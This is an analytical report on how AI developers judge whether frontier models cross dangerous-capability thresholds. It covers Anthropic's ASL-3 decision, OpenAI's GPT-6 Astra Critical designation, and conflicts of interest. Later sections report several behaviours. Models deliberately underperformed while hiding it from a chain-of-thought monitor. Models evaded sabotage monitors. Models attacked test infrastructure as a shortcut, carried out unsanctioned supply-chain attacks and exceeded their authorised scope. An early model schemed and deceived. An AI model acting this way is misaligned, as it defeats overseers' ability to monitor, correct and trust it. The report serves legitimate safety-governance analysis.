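| Long virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Concern if the model matches or beats experts on more than 80% | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

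On the first virology task, Opus 4 scored above the threshold Anthropic had set for ruling a model in. On the knowledge questions, it did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which had matched or beaten experts on 18 of 33. However, Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. A multiple-choice virology test was no longer useful because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the expert average of 22.1%.

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process. But both models made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Every participant in the planning trial also made critical errors.

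Version 2.2 of the policy required Anthropic to show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic could not do so, because one result was above the rule-in line and another was just under the limit. The evidence also fell well short of showing that the model had crossed the threshold, but the policy did not require that. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined whether the company's tests supported its decision. They did if the question is whether there was still a serious chance that the model had crossed the threshold, but they would not have supported a claim that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon.

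The published evidence also covers only part of the threshold. The threshold includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic ran no tests of its own for those. It relied on analysis by the British and American AI safety institutes for chemical risks and on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for radiological and nuclear risks, and did not publish the nuclear results.

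### What ASL-3 added, and what Anthropic ruled out

The new protections against misuse focused only on these weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen text) that checked what users sent and what the model wrote, and blocked a narrow class of dangerous information. Anthropic also monitored for successful attacks and offered rewards to people who found ways around the classifiers. It expected these measures to use a moderate amount of extra computing power and to block some legitimate questions.

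Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to stop well-organised criminals and similar groups from stealing the model's weights. One control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights are very large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, and Anthropic would have a better chance of noticing.

Anthropic stressed that it had not determined that Opus 4 required these protections. It promised to keep evaluating the model and said it might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

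Anthropic was more confident about Sonnet 4, but the table shows that the model scored between 50% and 80% on both virology tasks, a range in which Anthropic's own rules called for additional evaluation. Anthropic based its rule-out more on the planning trial and on Deloitte's specialists, who found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. The trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned further testing but did not expect it to change the conclusion.

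For Opus 4, the company also had to rule out ASL-4, which in this area covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. An outside expert tested versions of the model for two days and found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7, far below the threshold. All the models scored clearly below the rule-out line on four of six computational biology tasks. Many answers exceeded that line on the other two, though on some tasks the models could score well by looking up published results.

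Anthropic gave less weight to a test of creative biology, on which Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41. The company warned against clearing a model just because it is only slightly better than the previous one. If each of five models is slightly better than the one before, a developer could clear all five this way even though the fifth has crossed the threshold.

### OpenAI's precautions and Google DeepMind's alerts

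OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. As a precaution, it still treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry and activated the High safeguards.

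In February 2026 OpenAI did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. A model reaches High in this area if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI again lacked definitive evidence that its model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

The two companies reached similar verdicts, but only Anthropic's policy required the precaution. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership could have released the model without High safeguards despite the same uncertainty.

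OpenAI may also have had a different kind of evidence. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers and counted one trial that measured how much a model helped people, which was Anthropic's. It counted none at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Without such a trial, a developer has to estimate what people could do with a model from the model's answers and experts' opinions.

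Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, which are similar to the other companies' thresholds. To deal with uncertainty, the company also sets an alert threshold on its early-warning tests, low enough that a model should trigger the alert before it reaches the critical level. When a model triggers the alert, the company draws up a response plan. Extra testing is less burdensome than full safeguards, so it is worth starting at a lower value of p.

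In the February 2025 version of the framework, Google DeepMind left approval of these plans to "appropriate" governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. It did not specify which body would decide in a given case or what would happen if they disagreed. Outsiders therefore know less about who decides there than at Anthropic or OpenAI, whose frameworks name particular posts.

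Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the cybersecurity alert in 2025. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level but that a later version might within months. The company planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, also set off the cybersecurity alert, and Google DeepMind again found that the model had not reached the critical level.

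An alert is most useful the first time a model triggers it. Later models will usually trigger it too, so further alerts provide little information about how close those models are to the critical level. The company then has to judge this in some other way, as Anthropic did with its threshold for automated research.

### Ruling out an automated researcher

At first, Anthropic could use an easier test to rule out AI R&D-4, the threshold for fully automating an entry-level researcher's work. If a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, it could hardly do a researcher's whole job.

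By May 2025 that shortcut was starting to fail. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts (33%) at one of the software tasks, and Anthropic could rule the ability out only if the rate was below 20%. It still solved fewer than half of a second set of problems. On a harder set of small research tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.355, well below the rule-out threshold of 0.6, while Sonnet 3.7 had scored 0.440. Anthropic suspected that part of the gap arose because it had tuned the prompts for Sonnet 3.7, so Opus 4's score may have understated its ability.

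Anthropic also surveyed four members of its technical staff, who had each spent more than two hours trying Opus 4 on their own research tasks. All four said the model could not completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher. Anthropic had decided beforehand that the survey would support ruling out this capability if fewer than half said the model could do this and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold.

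The survey became much more important in November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached the benchmark scores below which Anthropic could easily rule out AI R&D-4. Anthropic therefore asked 18 of the employees who used the model most for coding whether it could fully automate an entry-level, remote-only research or engineering role. None thought it could.

Besides the count, Anthropic relied on its belief that the model would struggle to investigate problems and communicate as a junior researcher does, work coherently for several weeks, and judge situations broadly. However, it thought it plausible that a model with very good scaffolding might not be far from the threshold.

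Claude Opus 4.6 also roughly reached the benchmark thresholds, and in February 2026 Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and another survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* puts the number of staff surveyed at 16. This time Anthropic asked whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements in scaffolding and tools, and none of them thought it could.

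| Model | Date | Staff asked | Thought it could replace an entry-level researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0, even within three months |

If Anthropic had picked respondents at random from a large staff, unanimous answers from 4 people would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with about half the staff disagreeing. That limit falls to about 15% with 18 respondents and about 17% with 16. The later surveys are therefore reasonable evidence that few employees thought the models could replace a researcher.

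The employees' answers are weaker evidence that they were right. It makes sense to ask people who use a model every day, because they see its mistakes. But they may all underestimate what it could do with tools that nobody has built yet, and asking more employees would not correct a shared error. The answers also depend on how people interpret "fully automate". A model that does 95% of a job and fails at the rest has not fully automated it, though it could already be speeding up research a great deal.

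METR explains that Anthropic went from claiming that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate entry-level researchers' jobs to concluding that the risk of its models automating any kind of research and development was very low. Most of the autonomy tests had become too easy for the models, so the survey of 16 was the main evidence for both.

### Sabotage risk reports

Anthropic reduced its reliance on this judgement by doing most of what a positive verdict would have required. Version 2.2 required ASL-3 security for a model that crossed AI R&D-4, and the company already had this in place. For such a model, Anthropic also had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks from the model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level.

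When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it committed to making that argument in a "sabotage risk report" for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It had already published one for Opus 4. For Opus 4.5, it carried out only a preliminary audit of the model's behaviour, but was confident that it could make at least as strong a case. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, shortly after releasing the model.

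Writing a report was a sensible way to handle a doubtful rule-out. If Anthropic was wrong to rule out AI R&D-4, it would still have met most of the requirements triggered by that level. In the formula, C was only the effort of writing the report, so even a small p justified it. The company said openly that this would keep it in compliance without "difficult calls about edge cases".

Anthropic could not use the same approach for the next biological threshold, CBRN-4, which concerned help for state weapons programmes. In a trial with experts, Opus 4.5 was meaningfully more helpful than earlier models, though the experts' plans still contained errors that made them unworkable. Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed CBRN-4, but admitted that this was less clear than it would like, partly because it knew little about how state programmes work. Much of that information is secret.

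In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could not clearly rule out the capabilities that require it. Six months later, it had doubts about ruling out CBRN-4, but it invested in better tests, threat models and safeguards instead of activating ASL-4. The evidence for ruling out the capability was probably stronger in the second case, since Opus 4.5 had stayed below the rule-out line in the expert trial. The ASL-3 safeguards had also been ready to use in May, whereas Anthropic had not yet specified what ASL-4 would require for CBRN-4.

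The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic was right to release that model under ASL-3 but that the process behind the decision had broken down. He objected in particular to clearing a model based on an employee survey, though he considered every other company's system worse. In the second part of his review, he warned that the process was not on track to be reliable for Opus 5. His distinction between the decision and the method is fair, because Opus 4.6 may well have been far below the threshold, but a survey of 16 people could not measure how far.

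### The zone of ambiguity

Two weeks after publishing the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy, partly because models had come close to the policy's thresholds without clearly passing them. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had warned in a footnote to version 2.2 that there might be a substantial period in which it could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

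Anthropic had wanted to use its thresholds to decide when to add safeguards and to provide evidence that would persuade governments and competitors to do the same. Precaution worked for the first purpose. Anthropic reports that it put ASL-3 in place at a reasonable cost and that preparing for it led to better classifiers. If the company had waited for proof that a model had crossed the threshold, Opus 4 and its successors would have gone without these protections, and there was still no proof by September 2026.

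Precaution did not help with the second job, because "we cannot rule it out" is a good reason for a developer to add safeguards but a poor argument for a government to restrict a whole industry. Such a restriction has a much higher cost than adding classifiers to one company's product. Suppose the government puts this cost at 8 and the possible loss at 20, so its cutoff is 40%. If p is 30%, the developer is right to add safeguards, since its cutoff is 5%, and the government is right, by its own figures, to wait.

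A precautionary designation can also leave the original question open indefinitely. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would keep evaluating Opus 4, but better evidence takes time to collect, and the long laboratory trial it supported had been inconclusive. Once the safeguards are in place, a developer has less reason to find out whether a particular model needed them. This does little harm to safety while the safeguards stay on, but the developer learns less about how well its tests predict real danger, which it will need to know at the next threshold.

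This precautionary approach is harder to apply at the next threshold. Precaution is easy to justify when safeguards are ready and easy to adopt, as they were for ASL-3, but one company may not be able to achieve the safeguards for higher levels alone. A developer without them might have to stop if it assumes its model has reached the threshold. It therefore has a strong reason to want a clear answer about the model's capability when its tests are least conclusive.

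Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could comply easily, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose and rewrote the policy instead. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed under the new version. *Section 2*, a summary of part of that model's system card, describes an assessment that puts less emphasis on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on the overall level of risk. This lets Anthropic report its doubts without having to give a yes-or-no answer. But the chief executive and the officer still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and they have no better evidence for this than they had for the earlier decisions about thresholds.

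## GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's first Critical designation

In August 2026, OpenAI faced similar doubts about a model that might have reached Critical. At that level, its framework required it to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI had not yet published such a standard.

### From first warning to release

The case began soon after the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, played no part in the incident, but the company's response affected all its most capable models. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then let work resume gradually under new controls.

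On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical.

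On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI also said it would rewrite the framework.

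OpenAI did not give dates for the two-week pause. It later said the pause followed the Hugging Face incident, so the pause may have started before the conclusion about Astra. Fortune reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, but OpenAI wrote that day that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run, saying that new safety and security requirements were in place, but it continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. On 1 September it designated Astra Critical and, in the same post, judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. It began the release on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning, and at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

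### The evidence that Astra had crossed the threshold

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, and a hardened system has extra protections against attack. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", given only a high-level goal.

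OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High. Some results come from Irregular, an outside company that tests AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code (best of four attempts) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Breaking through software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
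| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware (Irregular) | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios solved at least once (Irregular) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI warned that this score may be inflated because Astra could have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On this test, Astra still did much better than Sol and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

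The most direct evidence came from tests by OpenAI's own security experts. They gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, then supervised it for safety and checked its results without offering any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it went from an ordinary user's access to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

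These trials are good evidence that Astra can work without human help, but weaker evidence that it can succeed against "many" hardened systems, because OpenAI describes only one browser and one operating system. Irregular tested a wider range of targets and saw Astra successfully attack browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A strict reader could accept every result and still doubt that Astra met the first condition.

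OpenAI did not specify which condition Astra had met. Its summary resembles the first condition but is looser, since it describes a model that finds and exploits flaws "without a person guiding each step" and does not mention severity levels. In biology, OpenAI compared Astra's scores with numerical thresholds and, as a precaution, treated the model as High. In cybersecurity, it said it believed, based on all the evidence together, that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. That belief is reasonable given how much the model did alone, but the published results are not conclusive.

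OpenAI rated Astra's other abilities lower, below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement. Astra scored 78.05% on a test of fixing real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, short of the score that would suggest High.

The system card also includes a reason to be cautious about these two negative findings. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read only the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect an attempt by Astra to underperform covertly.

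Astra was told to do this, so the test doesn't show that it hid any ability in its real evaluations. If it had hidden some, the cybersecurity finding would still hold, but the two negative findings might not.

### Did OpenAI follow its halt rule?

OpenAI's April 2025 framework included examples of safeguards and security controls for High models but none for Critical ones. The company therefore had to specify what Critical required while developing a model that might have reached that level. It did this over several weeks, first in posts and then in the system card.

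| Date | What OpenAI had specified in public | What it held back | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Types of control, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access, encryption of the model and monitoring of all agentic use | Work on Astra that did not meet the controls | Work on Astra that did |
| 18 August | Stronger isolation for code written by models, tighter network controls and continuous security testing | The largest run and a significant number of other workloads | Smaller-scale training and evaluations |
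| 1 September | Two dangers that safeguards must address: malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run, since 28 August |
| 3 September | Alignment tests before internal use, then a period of restricted internal access | Work that did not comply | Compliant internal work and the public release |

In the training work that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after 7 August, but substantial training continued with the remaining 41% or so.

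The argument that OpenAI complied is that the duty to halt applied only once it had determined that Astra was Critical, which it did on 1 September. When a model only appears likely to cross a threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to start work on safeguards. OpenAI did more than that in August, and by the time it designated Astra Critical, it had described safeguards for both development and release.

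The wording of the rule also helps OpenAI, because it required the company to have "specified" the safeguards but not to publish them or add them to the framework. OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not make the update a condition for continuing development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown in Astra's development as required by the framework, so from the start the company could present its actions as following the policy.

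The opposing argument is that Astra had quite possibly crossed the threshold by 7 August. OpenAI attributed the change in its assessment to more evidence and additional evaluations, although the model may also have improved because some training continued. The framework also calls for additional safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, which suggests that OpenAI should act before it reaches a final verdict.

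If the duty to halt began on 7 August, OpenAI probably broke the rule. The rule required a halt if there was no complete standard, but OpenAI continued the work that it judged secure enough. On 7 August it was still "implementing" the stricter controls. On 18 August it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the weeks since the Hugging Face incident. It may have finished defining them before 7 August, but it did not give a date.

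Whether OpenAI ever specified a Critical standard is also debatable. It never published a document with that name or explained how effective each safeguard had to be. If any list of controls that the company considers adequate counts as a specification, the rule could delay development only until the company wrote one. But the August measures were more than a list. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

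OpenAI's defence is strong for the period after 1 September and weaker for early August. The company seems to have followed the rule's purpose of avoiding the development of a Critical model without adequate protection more closely than it followed the word "halt". Publishing a dated Critical standard before the work resumed would have resolved most of the dispute.

The promised rewrite could still provide one. According to Constantin, OpenAI said the framework, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company updated its Model Spec on 29 October, but that is a separate document about how models should behave. By November 2026, OpenAI still appeared not to have released a revised Preparedness Framework, so the published text did not define what a Critical model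 requires.

### Whether the safeguards were sufficient

The 1 September post contained a second judgement, that Astra was safe enough to release. OpenAI says its leadership made this judgement on a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The leadership and the group both relied on an internal Safeguards Report, and the company published only a summary of it.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity prompts written to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also used separate systems to block harmful answers, and vetted users before giving them access to more advanced capabilities. Four private companies tried to defeat these protections before release, and none found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

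OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions with a simulation inspired by the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and a possible shortcut: attacking the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of tests and Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI amended the system card to say that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI had already released Astra by then, but the same limitation applied to the evidence behind the release decision.

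Monitoring was the second line of defence. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better in several tests. In one, they caught every successful attack, even when OpenAI had told Astra to hide what it was doing.

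OpenAI therefore relied heavily on Astra's good behaviour in tests. The company acknowledged in the system card that the monitor for outside users might miss misaligned behaviour, and that harm could occur before it intervened. This does not make the decision to release unreasonable, because the safeguards did not depend on monitoring alone.

### What outsiders could confirm

Outside testers confirmed some of OpenAI's claims before release. Irregular's results support the claim that Astra was much better at hacking than Sol, but not the claim that it could defeat fully hardened targets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra for abilities that could help it avoid monitoring. When AISI told models to control the content of their written reasoning, Astra complied in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%.

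AISI concluded that such abilities could help Astra evade monitoring, but did not test whether the model succeeded. AISI had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. These were probably the most relevant tests, because OpenAI was trying to contain the danger of a model taking unauthorised actions. OpenAI also published the findings in its own system card.

Outsiders could confirm even less about the pauses. There appears to be no independent account of which training stopped, when it stopped, or whether the work that continued met the new controls. The security flaws that Astra found are easier to verify in principle, because OpenAI reported them to the software's maintainers. OpenAI withheld the product names to protect systems that might still be vulnerable, which is sensible but prevents most other experts from checking the claims.

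On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned software supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI's case for release rested partly on encouraging results on authorised behaviour, and AISI's finding raises doubts about how far those results extend beyond OpenAI's own tests. The finding does not contradict the Critical designation, which concerns what Astra can do.

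### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The same day, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' account of the report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 because of its own test results, which is the clearest evidence that its internal process can stop a release. It had delayed parts of the original Astra's development but still released that model two days after the Critical designation. The reported reason for cancelling GPT-6.1 was the model's behaviour rather than its capability level, so the decision is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would make a capability finding that forced it to stop development.

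OpenAI presented the decision as the company's own, and it is not publicly known who made it. The chief executive or a delegate probably made it, since they have the final say on releases under the framework. There is no public evidence that the Safety and Security Committee intervened, and it is unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended against the release or the leadership acted first.

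## Conflicts of interest and how they can change a determination

OpenAI gave up a planned launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A finding that a model is dangerous usually hurts the developer's interests, and the people who make the finding work for the developer. This is a conflict of interest even if it never changes a determination.

### The cutoff when others bear most of the loss

Suppose there is a probability p that a model has crossed a threshold, and that safeguards costing C would prevent a loss of L if it has. A developer that cared equally about all harm would add the safeguards when p was greater than C/L. But a biological attack would mostly hurt people outside the company. If the developer pays all of C and suffers only a share s of L, it gains from adding them only when p is greater than C/(sL), which is a higher cutoff.

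With C at 1 and L at 20, the original cutoff is 5%. If s is 0.25, the developer's cutoff is 20%. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having crossed the capability threshold. Safeguards that cost 1 would prevent an expected loss of 2, so they are worth adding. The developer's own expected loss is only 0.5, so it would not add them if it followed its own interest.

Legal liability makes a developer bear more of the cost of harm, because victims can make it pay. Reputation does too, since customers and staff may leave a company whose model contributed to a disaster. Breaking a voluntary safety policy has a weaker effect. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) pointed out that it carries no penalty beyond possible damage to the company's reputation.

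Liability and reputation also have a limited effect, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If the most it can lose is 5, its cutoff stays at 20% even when L is 200 and the right cutoff is 0.5%. Self-interest is therefore least reliable for the largest harms.

A company loses more from a pause in training if it has already committed to paying for the hardware. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that includes Anthropic's deals for $500 billion in computing power.

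A developer can also reach a convenient answer without changing its cutoff. Suppose its staff sincerely apply a 5% cutoff to p, the probability that a model has reached a given capability level. If they talk themselves down from an estimate of 10% to 4%, they won't treat the model as having reached that level. OpenAI and Anthropic don't normally publish a value for p, so outsiders can't tell whether they used an optimistic estimate or a high cutoff.

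### Where an interest can enter

A developer that wanted to avoid burdensome findings could set thresholds that its models would not reach soon, or raise them as its models came closer. Some of Anthropic's changes fit this pattern. In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive and spread by itself, into a checkpoint. Reaching it would prompt more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would no longer automatically require them. Anthropic no longer believed that the ability, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3. In February 2026, it stopped treating the ability to do an entry-level researcher's work as a threshold. Not every change fits the pattern, however, since Anthropic added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could assist state weapons programmes.

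Developers have a lot of freedom in setting their capability thresholds. One of the two measures for OpenAI's Critical self-improvement threshold requires a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires progress to double in speed. The difference may be reasonable, since OpenAI's rule calls for a halt in development until the company has specified safeguards and Anthropic's doesn't. A lenient threshold can also delay more than one kind of protection. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the April 2025 version, expresses moderate concern about the cybersecurity thresholds in particular, because only that category triggers safeguards against a misaligned model.

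Bias in testing could be hard to spot even if every test were sound. Suppose a test detects 80% of the models that have crossed a threshold. If a developer repeats the test after every alarming result and accepts only two alarms in a row, the detection rate falls to 64% (0.8 × 0.8, assuming the runs are independent). Repeating the test also removes false alarms, so the practice is easy to defend, but it is biased because the developer does not repeat reassuring results. OpenAI's procedure allows a similar imbalance, because the Safety Advisory Group can clear a model on low automated scores alone, while high scores can lead to further study.

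If a developer's testing were biased, outside evaluators with similar access would regularly get higher scores than the developer did. Outsiders rarely repeat the same tests, so there is little public evidence either way. In 2024, Anthropic omitted basic elicitation techniques, which would have lowered its scores, but haste could explain the omission as well as bias could. Anthropic's testing of Opus 4 is evidence against bias, because the company counted the highest score from any version, including versions it had abandoned. Apollo, an outside evaluator, had advised against deploying an early version of Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. A reader commenting on Lovely's article complained that Anthropic did not hire Apollo again to test the final version, though Anthropic did publish Apollo's advice.

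Appointments would bias determinations if people who objected to a release tended to lose their posts. OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members, but there appears to be no public record of how they vote or why they leave. Anthropic's officer also has a senior research job. The Long-Term Benefit Trust was supposed to balance the company's insiders by choosing most of the board. Lovely cites a TIME report that the trust would appoint three of five directors by November 2024. In May 2025, Anthropic's website listed only four directors, and Lovely wrote that the trust appeared to have missed this commitment. Such a delay leaves insiders in control for longer, but it doesn't show that they used that control to change a finding.

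Pressure to meet a release date should be easier to detect, since it would shorten tests and delay reports until after the launch. There is some evidence of both. According to Lovely, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, and The Decoder also described reports of much shorter reviews. Google DeepMind took weeks to publish a safety report for its leading model that spring. An OpenAI employee boasted that an update to GPT-4o was the quickest yet for that line, days before the company withdrew the update because the model had become too flattering.

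Companies can also have innocent reasons for testing faster. OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning let it release better models more often, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. Companies have also delayed or cancelled launches. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin by listing decisions that had cost the company money, including strict filters on biology and a delay to Mythos, a series of highly capable models. thezvi accepts that these decisions were expensive but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

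Equity gives the people who make a determination a personal stake in the result. If it biased them, those with the largest holdings would be the most willing to clear models, but outsiders can't check this because the companies don't publish individual views. Anthropic recognises the problem when it chooses external reviewers. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the reviewers cannot have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. The policy sets no such rules for the chief executive and the officer. As far as is publicly known, both are co-founders, and they presumably own shares.

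The difference is partly practical, because excluding every shareholder would rule out most of the people who understand the models. But Anthropic's planned share sale makes the stake more important. Amodei also pointed to the company's contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, but the owners of the other 95% still gain from a higher share price.

### Why the pull reverses on progress scales

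When a model crosses a safety threshold, its developer may have to pay for safeguards, delay a launch or submit to outside review. Reaching a higher level on a progress scale attracts customers, investors and recruits, and usually brings no such obligations. A biased developer would therefore tend to understate capability in its safety findings and overstate it in its progress announcements.

In September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra below the High threshold for self-improvement and, three days later, announced that it had built an automated research intern. Both statements may be accurate, because the High threshold refers to a mid-career engineer, who is more capable than an intern, but bias would produce the same pattern. METR's conclusion that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration of its research is better evidence of a bias towards understatement. Anthropic has since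 acknowledged in an amended prospectus that it did not always identify significant acceleration immediately, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Slow measurement could explain this delay just as well as a conflict of interest.

Calvin describes another possible understatement, in which Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents where Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than evidence of misaligned goals. He says the company later walked back this claim. The letter concerned the model's motives rather than its capability level, but Anthropic had a similar interest in reassuring Congress.

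A frightening label can also be good publicity, since it suggests that a model is unusually powerful. If the publicity is worth B to the developer, the cutoff falls to (C − B)/(sL). With C at 1, s at 0.25, L at 20 and B at 0.5, the cutoff drops from 20% to 10%. If B is greater than C, the developer gains from the label however unlikely it is to be accurate. OpenAI's Critical designation probably made Astra more attractive to companies looking for flaws in their own software. But OpenAI also held back training and paid for much more monitoring, so publicity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

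Anthropic's prospectus shows how much a determination can depend on its audience. In September 2026, the company found that Opus 5.5 had not crossed the AI research threshold. It later told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company filed a second amendment saying it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its observations of current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it had written that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

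Zinner points out that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. Anthropic's policy also allows the company to count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. However, the company has different incentives when writing each document. Investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk, and news of faster research may attract buyers, so a company writing a prospectus has both legal and commercial reasons to report a positive finding.

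Under version 3.4 of the policy, the wording of a determination can also affect whether Anthropic must obtain an external review. It must do so if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. A determination about future models and the general pace of research doesn't seem to trigger this requirement. Nothing shows that Anthropic worded its findings to avoid a review, and it may commission one anyway.

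### Rule changes shortly before decisions

A developer can also avoid an unwelcome result by changing the rule that would produce it. More is known about Anthropic's rule changes because it records them more openly than most developers do.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Nearby decision |
|---|---|---|
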